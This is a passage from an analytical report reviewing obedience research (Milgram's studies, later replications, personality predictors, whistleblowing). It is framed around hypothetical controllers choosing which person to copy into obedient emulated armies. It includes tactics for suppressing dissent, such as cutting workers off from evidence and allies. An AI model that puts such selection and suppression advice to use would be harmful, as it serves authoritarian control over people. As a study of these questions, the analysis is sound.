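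Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris disagree, writing in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* that participants overwhelmingly reported believing in the shocks, and that obedient and disobedient people reported very similar levels of belief. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, about 56% said they had fully believed, and another 24% said they had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real. The dispute is partly about whether to count that 24% as believers, which brings belief to about 80%, or as doubters, which brings doubt to about 44%.

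Niemi and colleagues also ask why people would have been so upset if they knew the shocks were fake. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, had people give shocks to a computer-generated woman. They all knew that she wasn't real, but those who could see and hear her tended to respond, even physically, as if she were. (This also counts a little against Caplan's view that people would feel next to nothing for emulations.)

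A participant who said "I didn't think he was being harmed" had not necessarily seen through the experiment. He may have trusted the experimenter, who had assured him that the shocks caused no lasting damage. A soldier who fires tear gas into a crowd because his officer calls it harmless is in a similar position. At least until he sees the results, someone who accepts such assurances is nearly as useful to a controller as someone who would knowingly do harm.

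Other doubts concern the script. Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often went beyond his four prods in ways that probably affected the results. Kaposi (2021), in *Please continue*, listened to 140 sessions and heard almost no aggressive coercion. The experimenter used "Please continue" nearly three times as often as the other prods combined, and people almost always continued when he said it, but they tended to leave when he argued with them. The two accounts may be compatible, since he could depart from the script without bullying anyone, but they give rather different impressions of how much pressure he applied.

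The participants also departed from their instructions. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of 136 recordings. For each shock, the participant was supposed to complete five steps: read the question, assess the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the obedient participants completed all five steps every time. They skipped or spoiled at least one step in 48.4% of their shock sequences. For participants who later refused to continue, the figure was 30.6% while they were still giving shocks.

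Obedient participants often read the next question while the learner was screaming, so he couldn't hear it and was bound to get it wrong. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins reports that they did this in 28.7% of the sequences in which he protested, compared with 9.4% for defiant participants. Seven of the people who eventually refused had made no procedural errors before then. Kaposi and Sumeghy think the experimenter's silence about these lapses turned an orderly experiment into senseless violence. They accept that the tapes can't show whether people were panicking, forgetting or deliberately hurrying to finish.

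In Milgram's laboratory, the people who followed instructions most closely were more likely to refuse the order to keep giving shocks. This should worry anyone who plans to pick templates by their record of careful, rule-abiding work. The people who refused may simply have been paying more attention, including to the learner.

*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, argues that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance and then presented the result as a discovery about human nature. That is a fair objection to quoting 65% as a fact about humanity. But controllers could adjust their procedures in the same way, so it matters to them that this works. The exact percentages are unreliable, and some of the people who obeyed doubted that anyone was being hurt. Still, critics have not explained away the people who believed the shocks were real and continued, or how much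 obedience varied between situations. The later replications also show that a polite stranger can get most people to continue past a victim's first demand to stop.

### Two explanations of obedience

Milgram eventually settled on the theory that his participants had entered an "agentic state". *The Perils of Obedience* describes a person who comes to see himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes and therefore no longer feels responsible for his actions. He may care a great deal about doing the job properly, but he lets the person in charge decide whether it should be done.

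Caspar's work provides some support for this. When her volunteers gave shocks under orders, they felt less control, less responsibility and less empathy for the victim than when they chose freely. But they may have felt less responsible because they were obeying, in which case the feeling doesn't explain why they obeyed. The theory also fits poorly with the behavior of Milgram's participants, who were in obvious distress. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, many tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer as they read it out. The theory doesn't readily explain why 14 of the first 40 men refused in the same room, under the same orders, either. Milgram could reply that some people and some situations make it harder to enter the state, but then the theory predicts very little.

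Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue instead that people do harm because they identify with an authority who makes it seem virtuous. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam who pooled Milgram's results.) They call this "engaged followership". They think the participants wanted to help science, and continued as long as they identified more with the experimenter and his project than with the man they believed they were shocking. This would explain why so few people shocked a friend, and why people obeyed so little when two experimenters disagreed.

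It would also explain why the bluntest orders worked badly. In Burger's replication, nobody who heard the fourth prod, "You have no other choice", went on. But the prods come in a fixed order, so in Milgram's and Burger's experiments only people who had already resisted three times heard it. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided that problem in a later experiment that tried different instructions. The most successful was an appeal to the value of the research, as the University of Queensland (2014) reported. However, the task was unpleasant but much milder, with no apparent torture.

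More direct tests have given mixed results. Birney and colleagues ran four studies to see whether people go further for a science they regard as more scientific. The third, which PsyPost describes, found no difference between neuroscience and social science. Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, measured how strongly volunteers identified with an experimenter who ordered them to give real, mildly painful shocks. Those who identified more with her refused no less often. In an earlier study by Caspar and colleagues, identification was correlated with obedience, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between people. The shocks in these tests were mild and the volunteers had only just met the experimenter, and commitment to a cause might have more influence when the order is terrible. For now,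 engaged followership explains the results of Milgram's variations better than those of the newer experiments.

Obedience can also be explained without a special mental state or commitment to a cause. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a recent Polish paper on the agentic state, mentions the social rule against openly defying an authority, surprise at being put in an unexpected role, and the tendency to continue what one has started. If that tendency is important, a person who climbs to 450 volts in 30 small steps might refuse an order to start there. A selector who had only watched the climb would then overestimate how readily that person would obey a sudden order to shoot.

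A selector would look for quite different people under the two main theories. If Milgram was right, the best template is someone who readily leaves moral questions to superiors. She wouldn't have to believe in the controllers' aims, which makes her easy to find and employ. But, like any docile person, she might serve a rival as willingly if he stole her saved state and woke a copy in a convincing headquarters. She could also become less reliable when unsupervised, as Milgram's participants did when the experimenter left.

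If Haslam and Reicher are right, the controllers need a believer. In this report's terms, they would be choosing for loyalty, and obedience would follow from it. Such a template might be much better at working alone, as Hanson's galley captain has to. *Shock Treatment* cites recent historical work suggesting that Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, was no mere puppet and pursued his task with conviction and considerable creativity. A believer would probably also refuse to work for a thief. But somebody who gives 450-volt shocks for science might refuse to give a 15-volt shock for a political party she detests, so her obedience to one authority is poor evidence that she would obey another.

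People could need both a cause they accept and someone to take the blame, and the balance may differ from person to person. A selector would therefore want to test whether a candidate obeys the actual authority she is meant to serve, for the actual purpose, and then what she does when someone else gives the orders.

### Obedient in which situation?

Milgram drew his participants from roughly the same population throughout. When someone else pressed the switches, 92.5% of them continued to the highest voltage, but when two peers refused, only 10% did. The 2.5% at the bottom of the table does not really measure disobedience, because nobody had ordered those people to raise the voltage. The base rate that mattered so much in the earlier calculation of a test's usefulness therefore depends on the order and on who else is in the room, so it is not fixed for a given population.

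The same figures limit what a selector can learn by watching someone obey once. Suppose a candidate passes the test with the learner shouting from the next room, as 62.5% of people do. Only 10% of people obey when two peers refuse. Even if all of that 10% would also have passed the easier test, the chance that the candidate is among them is 16% (10 divided by 62.5). Someone picked at random has a 10% chance, so the selector's elaborate deception raises the chance from 10% to at most 16%.

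It would be better to test people in the hardest situation, where two peers rebel. Anyone who kept obeying there would also obey in easier situations if people differed only in how much pressure it takes to make them refuse. Engaged followership suggests that they differ in other ways too. A devout soldier might keep defending a shrine however many others mutinied, but refuse an order to burn one down even if nobody pressed him to rebel. Controllers who want "an obedient person" would first have to decide who will give her orders, whom she will be told to hurt, and whether she will ever see another officer refuse.

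## Can personality tests identify who will obey?

Running an experiment like Milgram's on every candidate would be slow and expensive, and the candidates might realize it was staged. A questionnaire would be much cheaper, if the answers predicted who would obey. Milgram looked for such a predictor. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) reports that he was certain obedience had a complex basis in personality but admitted he had not found it. Psychologists have since compared personality and obedience in the same people in at least a dozen experiments, but most were small and their results often conflict.

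### The early search for an obedient type

Milgram and his research assistant Alan Elms made the first attempt to link obedience to personality in 1966, with some of the people who had taken part in the first four versions of the experiment. They used the California F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire meant to detect an "authoritarian personality", someone who submits to authority and is harsh towards people who break the rules. Fully obedient participants scored higher than those who had refused, both on this scale and on a measure of social responsibility.

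A well-known flaw of the F-scale is that agreeing with any of its statements raises the score, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read score high without being especially authoritarian. This makes it a poor questionnaire for most purposes, but a controller might be looking partly for that readiness to agree. Schooling could also explain some of the difference, if people with less schooling both score higher on the F-scale and defer more readily to a scientist.

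Authoritarianism has nevertheless held up better than most other traits. Bègue and colleagues cite two later research projects, in Canada and the Netherlands, that also linked it to obedience, and a review that lists exceptions. They mention single studies linking obedience to trustfulness, hostility, social intelligence and a feeling of being forced into a subordinate position. It is hard to imagine one person with all these traits, and Bègue and colleagues say some of the studies fell below minimal standards. In many other studies, personality did not predict obedience. A close copy of Milgram's procedure in Spain found no difference in obedience between introverts and extraverts. In a more recent experiment, people could refuse an unethical request or report it, and none of the standard personality measures distinguished those who obeyed from those who didn't.

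In a 1991 review of the early work, the psychologist Thomas Blass argued that traits with only a weak theoretical connection to obedience shouldn't be expected to predict it. This is sensible, because a researcher who tries twenty unrelated traits will on average find one that seems to work by chance. But a trait with a strong theoretical connection may not predict obedience either. For example, Blass found mixed results for locus of control, the degree to which people believe that they, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them.

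Jerry Burger's replication, which stopped everyone at 150 volts, used questionnaires to measure two traits that ought to affect obedience. One was desire for control, the wish to make one's own decisions and run one's own life. The teaching site Psychology Rocks' *Factors affecting obedience* reports that people who refused scored significantly higher on it than those who were ready to continue. But the difference disappeared among participants who had first watched someone else refuse. So a test that predicts obedience when people face an authority alone may stop working once they see a colleague refuse.

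The other trait was empathic concern, the tendency to feel for people in trouble. In Time's *Replicating Milgram*, Burger explains that people with a lot of empathic concern showed reluctance earlier but were no more likely to refuse. His team later analyzed what the participants had said aloud. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that worrying about the learner's wellbeing had no bearing on whether someone went past 150 volts. People who said they were responsible for their own actions were the least likely to go on.

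Burger's finding seems to contradict Elms and Milgram's because "responsibility" means something different in each study. Elms and Milgram's questionnaire measured responsibility to the community, such as doing one's share and keeping one's promises. Burger's participants were talking about responsibility for a particular act. A controller might want a template with a lot of the first kind and very little of the second, so a questionnaire that mixed them up would be useless to him. Burger's finding also comes from remarks participants made during and after the session, so it doesn't show that anyone could have identified these people beforehand.

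In *Obedience Lite*, Elms objects that Burger got his replication past an ethics board by removing much of the stress that had made Milgram's results interesting and relevant to real atrocities. He accepts that the milder procedure could still be used to study personality. But traits that matter only under severe strain might not show up in a session that ends at the learner's first demand for release.

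Two experiments with American students show how little we can learn from small groups. In *Neuroticism and Negative Affect Influence the Reluctance to Engage in Destructive Obedience*, Zeigler-Hill, Southard and Archer had 33 students punish mistakes with blasts of noise instead of shocks. The most reluctant students were low in neuroticism but felt very bad during the session. Perhaps calm people take their own distress more seriously because they rarely feel it. But a selector can't measure in advance how bad someone will feel, and establishing a pattern that depends on two variables at once takes far more than 33 people.

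The other experiment put 39 psychology students through 15 rounds of fake shocks and compared their behaviour with their scores on the Big Five and the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a taste for manipulating people). None of these traits was meaningfully associated with obedience, but very few students refused, so there was little variation to predict. The researcher also measured reluctance by how soon and how often students needed prodding. More conscientious students were more reluctant, and no other trait mattered.

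### The French game show

Bègue and colleagues found the opposite. Their participants had taken part in an earlier experiment disguised as the pilot of a television game show. A market-research company had recruited 80 adults from in and around Paris, and the researchers excluded four who knew about Milgram. Each of the remaining 76 received 40 euros and met an accomplice posing as another player. A rigged draw always made the participant the questioner and the accomplice the contestant.

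On stage, the host, a weather forecaster on French national television, explained that the contestant had to memorise 27 pairs of words and would get an electric shock for each mistake, starting at 20 volts and rising in 20-volt steps to 460. The pair would "win" if the questioner got through all 27 questions, but there was no prize because this was only a pilot. The contestant sat strapped to a chair behind a closed door and made 24 mistakes, as planned. From 80 volts the questioner heard recorded groans, followed by cries of pain, demands to stop and screams. After 380 volts the contestant refused to answer, and after 420 he was silent. If the questioner hesitated, the host gave up to five prods. Four resembled Milgram's, and in the fifth the host asked what the audience would think.

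When the host was present throughout, 81% of 32 people continued to the end. Only two of seven other players finished when she left the stage at 80 volts and did not return. In a third version, a production assistant ran on stage at 120 volts and asked for the game to be stopped because it was immoral, and 74% still finished. In a fourth, the players believed that the show would be broadcast, and 72% finished.

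About eight months later, an interviewer telephoned the people who had played with the host present and offered them 20 euros to answer an opinion poll. Sixty-six agreed, not knowing that the poll was connected to the game show. They rated how well 40 adjectives described them, placed themselves on a political scale from extreme left to extreme right, and answered questions about petitions, demonstrations, strikes and occupations. The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which compare people's order on one measure with their order on another.

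| Trait or attitude | Rank correlation with the highest shock given | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
| Placing oneself further to the right | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.51 |
| Agreeableness | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.47 |
| Neuroticism | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.03 | −0.22 to 0.29 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Bègue and colleagues had predicted the results for conscientiousness and agreeableness, which makes them more credible. Conscientious people would presumably feel bound by the rules of the game. For agreeable people, stopping would have meant upsetting the friendly celebrity standing next to them, while the man they were hurting was behind a door. Giving way to whoever is in the room is close to docility. Both traits still predicted obedience when the researchers included all five personality traits in one analysis.

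The result about politics is harder to apply elsewhere. People on the right may have more respect for authority in general, or they may have had more respect for the authority in this experiment. A revolutionary government might find its most obedient servants on the left. The activism result is weaker still. Women with a rebellious record gave lower shocks, but there was no such link among men, and the gap between the sexes could easily be due to chance. The scoring as published would also reverse the result, so there is presumably a misprint.

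Jarrett (2014), in *Friendly, conscientious people are more prone to "destructive obedience"*, presents the study as a challenge to the idea that Milgram's situation simply overwhelmed people's characters. The challenge is fairly weak, because the interval for agreeableness only just excludes zero. In the three versions that Bègue and colleagues pooled, about 77% of people gave every shock, so the correlations also depend heavily on the roughly 15 who stopped.

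The personality may also not have come first. A woman who has shocked a screaming stranger because the rules required it might later describe herself as dutiful, since that is more comfortable than calling herself cruel or cowardly. Bègue and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but point out that personality is fairly stable in adults and that any effect of the game would probably have faded in eight months. That seems reasonable, but 0.34 is still not strictly a predictive validity, because the personality scores weren't used to predict who would obey.

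The opposite result among the 39 students is a more serious problem. If the true correlation were 0.34, a study of that size would miss it more than four times in ten. The small sample could therefore explain a failure to find a link between conscientiousness and obedience, but it less easily explains why conscientious students resisted more. In the tape recordings from Milgram's laboratory, too, the participants who followed the procedure most carefully were more likely to refuse in the end. Conscientiousness may strengthen whichever duty a person recognises, which might be finishing the game in a television studio or not hurting a classmate among psychology students.

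### Real shocks and repeated orders

Caspar avoided two problems of these experiments by using real shocks and giving each person many orders. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, she tested 179 volunteers in pairs. One gave the other shocks, and they swapped roles halfway through. The person giving shocks heard through headphones 64 orders to give a mildly painful shock and 32 orders not to, and could see the other volunteer's hand twitch on a screen. Caspar counted how often each person refused to give a shock, rather than only classing people as obedient or disobedient.

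The volunteers had already filled in questionnaires about money, morality, authoritarianism, empathy and the dark triad. Only two scores clearly correlated with refusing. People refused less if they thought respect for authority was important in judging right and wrong (a correlation of −0.26) or if they cared about purity, meaning decency and self-restraint (−0.30). With 179 people, the margins of error are narrower than in the French study. The authority correlation probably lies between −0.12 and −0.39.

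An authoritarianism questionnaire gave no clear result, even though its statements, such as "We should believe what our leaders tell us", seem to measure obedience almost directly. Measures of empathy and the dark triad didn't help either. Caspar's result, Burger's and that of the 39 students all suggest that a controller gains little by looking for callous people, because kind people give the shocks about as often, at least when the shocks are mild or the session is short.

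Caspar also reports that attitude to authority was the best predictor in her earlier work with Rwandans born after the 1994 genocide. *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* describes a similar procedure, in which pairs of strangers in Rwanda and Belgium took turns giving and receiving shocks. Because the result appeared twice, in such different groups, it deserves more confidence than any of the single findings from the 1960s and 1970s. Caspar recommends using the authority score to recruit volunteers who are likely to disobey, because she has trouble finding enough of them. Controllers could use the same score to find people who are likely to obey.

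They would still have to allow for everything else that affected refusal. Volunteers refused 20% of orders on average when Caspar gave them a scientific reason for the orders, compared with 43% when she gave no reason. Paying them five cents a shock cut refusals from 45% to 25%. Converted to correlations, these effects are roughly 0.29 and 0.27, about the same as those of the two moral attitudes. The other volunteer's behaviour mattered more. Volunteers worked in pairs, and the behaviour of the one who gave shocks first had a correlation of 0.51 with that of the partner who received them and then took a turn giving them. The partners were strangers, so the correlation can't be explained by similar people choosing each other. The second person may have been taking revenge, returning a kindness or copying. Whichever it was, the first person's behaviour during their half hour together predicted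 the second person's obedience better than any questionnaire did.

Controllers might hope to do better by starting with people who have chosen a career that involves taking orders. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) compared how 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians, each lying in a brain scanner, responded to orders to shock someone. The cadets refused less often, but the difference was modest. In one of the two parts of the experiment, 62% of cadets refused at least a tenth of the orders to give a shock, compared with 75% of civilians. In the other part, the figures were 66% and 71%. Every cadet refused at least once, and six refused more than nine times in ten, so controllers who picked one of these cadets at random would have about a one in nine chance of copying someone who refused nearly every order to give a shock.

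The cadets may have been more obedient because of their characters, their training or the money. Civilians kept the five cents they earned for each shock, but the cadets' earnings went to a charity or similar organisation because cadets are not allowed to earn extra income during working hours. Some cadets may have felt that they were hurting one person slightly to help others. The experimenters had also explicitly told everyone that they were free to refuse, because nobody in the pilot studies had refused. No army would give its soldiers that reminder, so refusal would probably be much rarer in a barracks. Five civilians, but no cadets, repeatedly gave shocks when ordered not to. A controller worried about unauthorised cruelty might value that difference more than the cadets' slightly lower refusal rate.

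### Choosing the top one per cent

Suppose 65% of people would obey a certain order, as in Milgram's first published study, and the controllers have a test whose scores correlate with obedience at 0.34, the figure for conscientiousness. They test many people and keep only the top-scoring 1%.

If the tendency to obey follows a bell curve and 65% of people obey, the dividing line between obeying and refusing is 0.39 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) below the mean. The top 1% of scorers average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Because the correlation is only 0.34, they average 0.34 × 2.67 = 0.91 standard deviations above the mean in their tendency to obey. That tendency still varies among them, with a standard deviation of about 0.95, so the dividing line is (0.91 + 0.39) / 0.95 = 1.37 of these standard deviations below their average. About 91% of a bell curve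 lies above that point, and this is the share of top scorers expected to obey.

The table shows the same calculation for both ends of the study's confidence interval, and for an order that only one person in ten would obey, the rate Milgram found when two peers refused.

| Correlation of test with obedience | If 65% of people would obey | If 10% of people would obey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no selection) | 65% | 10% |
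| 0.11 | 75% | 16% |
| 0.34 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.54 | 98% | 57% |

For the easier order, selection cuts the risk of refusal from 35% to 9%, a large reduction for a test that consists of eight adjectives on a telephone survey. In an army of copies, though, the remaining 9% is the risk that nearly all of them refuse together. For the harder order, the person selected would still be more likely than not to refuse, unless the true correlation is close to the top of its range.

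Combining scores could predict obedience better. Conscientiousness, agreeableness and political position are only weakly correlated with each other in Bègue and colleagues' data, and the best weighted sum of all three would correlate at nearly 0.5 with the shocks people gave. But weights fitted to 66 people almost always work less well on others, and nobody has tested these weights on a new group.

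Other features of the study suggest that 0.34 may be too low. The game stopped at 460 volts, so people who would barely go that far got the same score as those who would have continued well beyond it. If the shock level had captured the whole range of obedience, the correlation might have been as high as 0.47. The questionnaire was also short and imprecise, and by the usual correction, a perfect measure of conscientiousness would have had a correlation of about 0.41. These adjustments make selection look more effective, but both assume that the original 0.34 is right.

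The results also may not hold for extreme scorers, since a group of 66 people contains, on average, fewer than one person from the top 1%. Extremely conscientious people might be extremely obedient, but they might also include an unusual number with rigid principles, who would die rather than falsify a record.

### Choosing the person or arranging the situation

Some psychologists reply that a correlation of 0.34 is not small for psychology. Bègue and colleagues cite a calculation by David Funder and others that the effects of Milgram's changes to the situation correspond to correlations of between 0.30 and 0.40. By this measure, character matters about as much as circumstances. This counts against the idea that only situations matter, but the comparison depends heavily on which situations are used. Moving the experiment from Yale to an office in Bridgeport corresponds to a correlation of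 about 0.15, while adding two peers who refuse corresponds to about 0.55.

In the game show, 81% of ordinary people finished with the host present, and two of seven, or 29%, finished after she had left. If the test worked equally well without her, choosing the top 1% of scorers would raise the share who obey unsupervised from 29% to about 64%. An unselected person under supervision would still be more likely to obey.

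With only seven people, the true figure without the host could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. When Milgram's experimenter was out of the room, 22.5% of people obeyed. The same selection would raise that to about 56%, still below the 62.5% of unselected people who obeyed when he was in the room. Putting a supervisor in the room therefore seems to raise obedience about as much as picking one candidate in a hundred.

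Controllers can do both, which in the game show would bring the figure to about 97%. They would rely on selection mainly for posts where supervision is impossible, such as a patrol far from headquarters or a programme that works much faster than any human can follow. There is hardly any evidence on how well selection would work for those posts. Bègue and colleagues left out the seven people whose host had walked away, because no authority was present, and results from so few people would have meant little anyway. The traits that make someone obey a celebrity standing beside them could be quite different from those that make someone carry out orders alone, and agreeableness in particular might not help when nobody is there to please.

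### Candidates who know what the test is for

The Parisians surveyed by telephone had no reason to lie about their personalities, because they thought they were answering an opinion poll and received 20 euros whatever they said. A candidate for copying would have strong reasons to lie and could do so easily, since anyone can see how an army wants people to answer "I follow the rules". Someone who wanted the job would exaggerate her orderliness, and a prisoner who dreaded being copied might claim to be messy and rebellious.

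Faking does the most damage when selectors accept very few candidates. Suppose one candidate in 200 knows how the test is scored and gives perfect answers. If the selectors take the top 1%, half of the people they select will be fakers. If the fakers are otherwise ordinary people, the share of those selected who obey drops from 91% to about 79%. If they are opponents of the regime who intend to refuse, it drops to about 46%. When the controllers want only one template and take the highest scorer, a single opponent who knows how the test is scored could become the template.

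An opponent who became the template for an army of copies might be able to paralyse all of it, whereas one who infiltrated an ordinary army would control only one rifle. The people with the most reason to fake obedience are therefore among those the controllers most need to exclude. Selectors could ask friends and colleagues to describe a candidate, or hide the purpose of the test, as Bègue and colleagues did. Both would be harder once people knew the state was looking for somebody to copy.

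Even honest candidates may be too similar for the test to tell them apart, a problem psychologists call range restriction. A correlation of 0.34 among the general public depends partly on the contrast between very careless and very careful people. If the candidates are all officers who have survived years of inspections, the careless ones have already left. If the officers' conscientiousness varied only half as much as the public's, the correlation would fall to about 0.18. The officers might be more obedient than average as a group, but the questionnaire would be much less helpful in choosing between them.

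Range restriction can also lead researchers to underestimate a test. If almost everyone in an experiment obeys, as the 39 students did, no questionnaire can do much to explain the differences between them. Researchers can solve this by using an order that about half of the participants will refuse, but this is hard to do ethically because the orders most people refuse tend to be terrible.

### Predicting one act and predicting many

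Most of these studies also compare a personality score, which summarises years of habits, with a single decision. That decision might be affected by whether the participant slept badly, disliked the experimenter's voice or suspected a trick. Personality psychologists reply that nobody should expect a trait to predict one act well. Averaging many acts by the same person partly cancels out these chance influences, so the trait should predict the average better than it predicts any single act.

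A simple example shows how much averaging over several decisions could help. Suppose that any two of a person's decisions to obey have a correlation of 0.2, and that a test also has a correlation of 0.2 with each decision. The test's correlation with the average of ten decisions is then 0.38. With 64 decisions it is 0.43, and it can never exceed 0.45 however many decisions the researchers add. The correlation rises because an average is a more accurate record of what the person is like than a single decision.

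Caspar makes the related point that one decision per person is too unreliable for brain measurements. Her own experiment averaged dozens of decisions, yet none of her questionnaires did better than 0.30. This suggests that averaging doesn't do much to improve personality tests' predictions, but it isn't decisive, because all 64 orders to give a shock came in one session, from the same voice, with the same hand on the screen. Averaging them removes the effect of a moment's inattention, but not of anything that lasted the whole session, such as a volunteer's liking for her partner. To find out whether averaging works, researchers would need to observe the same people on different days, under different authorities and with different victims, which none of these experiments did.

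Averaging matters most to controllers who want routine obedience. A ministry staffed by copies of one clerk gives thousands of small orders a day and can tolerate a few refusals as long as the average is high. A ruler who fears being overthrown may depend on the copies obeying a single order they have never received before. The test in the example has a correlation of only 0.2 with obedience to that order, even though its correlation with average obedience is 0.43. If 65% of people would obey the order, choosing from the top 1% of scorers would raise the figure to about 83%, leaving roughly a one in six chance that the army refuses.

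## Can anyone predict who will refuse on grounds of conscience?

Controllers who can't accept a one in six risk of refusal might skip the questionnaires and ask people what they would do. Milgram tried this before his experiments by describing the procedure to psychiatrists, students, academics and middle-class adults, who agreed that virtually everyone would refuse. The psychiatrists, Milgram writes, expected most people to stop by 150 volts, 4% to reach 300 and about one in a thousand to give the highest shock. Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment* reports that Yale psychology students expected 1.2% to give the highest shock, compared with the 65% who did in the first published study. According to The Open University, members of the public thought people would stop at around 140 volts, but the average was 368 volts.

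A psychiatrist who knows Milgram's results would be unlikely to predict that only one person in a thousand would obey to the end, but she could still be badly wrong about a new situation. In *Defying Unjust Authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) ordered participants to make 15 increasingly hostile remarks to someone who kept failing at a task. This sounds much milder than giving electric shocks, yet only 30% followed the orders to the end.

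### Almost nobody expects to obey

In the experiment in *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012), people could report the authority as well as refuse him. An experimenter at VU University Amsterdam told 149 students, one at a time, about a sensory deprivation study in Rome. He said all six participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on to save their data. He now wanted to repeat the study on students because their brains might be more sensitive.

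Each student had already given the experimenter the names of a few fellow students. He asked the student to write them an enthusiastic message persuading them to take part, without mentioning the ill effects. Then he left the student alone for seven minutes with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to a university ethics committee. The researchers described all this to another 138 students and asked what they and the average student would do.

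| Response | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for the average student | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

If the forecasters were like the people who went through the experiment, at least 73% of them were wrong about what they would do. A controller who screened people by asking them to predict their own behavior would turn away 96% of them, most of whom would have obeyed. The forecasters never went through the experiment themselves, so nobody knows whether the few who expected to obey were more obedient than the rest.

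A controller should worry more about the whistleblowers than about the open refusers, because nine of the 14 whistleblowers wrote the message as asked and then reported the study anonymously. An observer who saw only the messages would have counted 123 students as obedient, though about 7% of them had reported the study.

After the decision, the students answered questionnaires on six personality traits (roughly the Big Five plus honesty and humility) and on how they preferred to divide gains between themselves and others. None of these measures distinguished the obedient students from those who refused or reported, and neither did sex, religion or churchgoing. This is weak evidence that personality is irrelevant, because a comparison with only 14 whistleblowers would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. Bocchiaro and colleagues recommend testing more than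 250 people, with measures more closely related to the decision.

They point to a survey by Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton about the trial of Lieutenant Calley for the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. People who thought a citizen's job was to follow rules or support the government tended to excuse obedience, while those who thought citizens should question policy tended to hold individuals responsible. But the survey measured opinions about somebody else's crime, and the Amsterdam forecasts show that such opinions can differ greatly from what people do.

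Employers control some of the conditions for whistleblowing. Drawing on a 2012 study by Marcia Miceli and colleagues, The Psychologist advises organisations to teach staff what counts as sufficient evidence, stop co-workers from dismissing one another's concerns and give staff a sense of leverage. Controllers could do the reverse by limiting their workers' access to evidence, allies and people to complain to.

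### Does moral conduct carry over from one situation to another?

Watching how candidates behave in one setting when they think nobody is looking may tell a selector little about how they would behave in another. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat when marking their own tests, to exaggerate their scores in athletic contests, and to keep a coin left in a puzzle box. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and the average correlation between different tests was about 0.23.

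With a correlation of that size, a child's average over ten tests would correlate at about 0.75 with her average over ten more, which is good enough to sort honest children from dishonest ones. But it would correlate at only 0.42 with her behaviour in the next single test, and no number of earlier tests could raise that figure above 0.48.

The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that correlations between personality measures and behaviour in a particular situation rarely exceed 0.3. John Doris concluded from such findings in *Lack of Character* (2002) that few people have a general trait such as honesty or courage, although they may have much narrower ones. For example, an accountant might never falsify a figure at work but lie to his wife every week.

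One reply, associated with the psychologist Seymour Epstein, is that traits predict a person's average behaviour, as the 0.75 illustrates. Some philosophers reply that real virtue has always been rare, so an experiment in which most people behave badly doesn't show that nobody has it. If so, a controller who wanted to avoid virtuous people would have few to exclude, but he would have to be able to recognise them. Milgram tested each person only once, so his results can't show whether the people who refused would also have refused a different wrong order, as a generally virtuous person should.

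Mischel himself, with Yuichi Shoda and other colleagues, later found that children at a summer camp behaved consistently within particular kinds of situations. One child might regularly become aggressive when an adult warned him but not when other children teased him, while another did the opposite. A selector could learn such patterns only for situations in which he had already watched the candidate.

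Perhaps conscientious refusal depends on how important morality is to a person's sense of self, which psychologists call "moral identity". *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.25. The correlation was larger in studies where people reported their own behaviour as well as their own identity. *Linking moral identity with moral emotions* (Lefebvre and Krettenauer, 2019) found larger correlations with moral emotions, from 0.24 to 0.38 depending on how researchers measured the emotion. Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures do.

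In Amsterdam, 23.5% of the students refused or reported the study. If moral identity had a correlation of 0.22 with refusing or reporting, the rate would be about 9% among the lowest-scoring 1% and about 44% among the highest-scoring 1%. So even someone who chose from the highest-scoring 1% to find a police officer who would defend a constitution against the president would be more likely than not to get one who obeyed.

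### People who refused to kill

People who refuse orders in a laboratory risk little. In July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp ordered Reserve Police Battalion 101, made up largely of middle-aged men from Hamburg, to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the Polish village of Józefów. Unusually, he also let any of the older men who didn't feel up to it step out. About a dozen of the battalion's nearly 500 men did. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning used postwar interrogations to reconstruct the day. He estimated that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of the shooting at some point, and that at least 80% kept shooting until about 1,500 people were dead.

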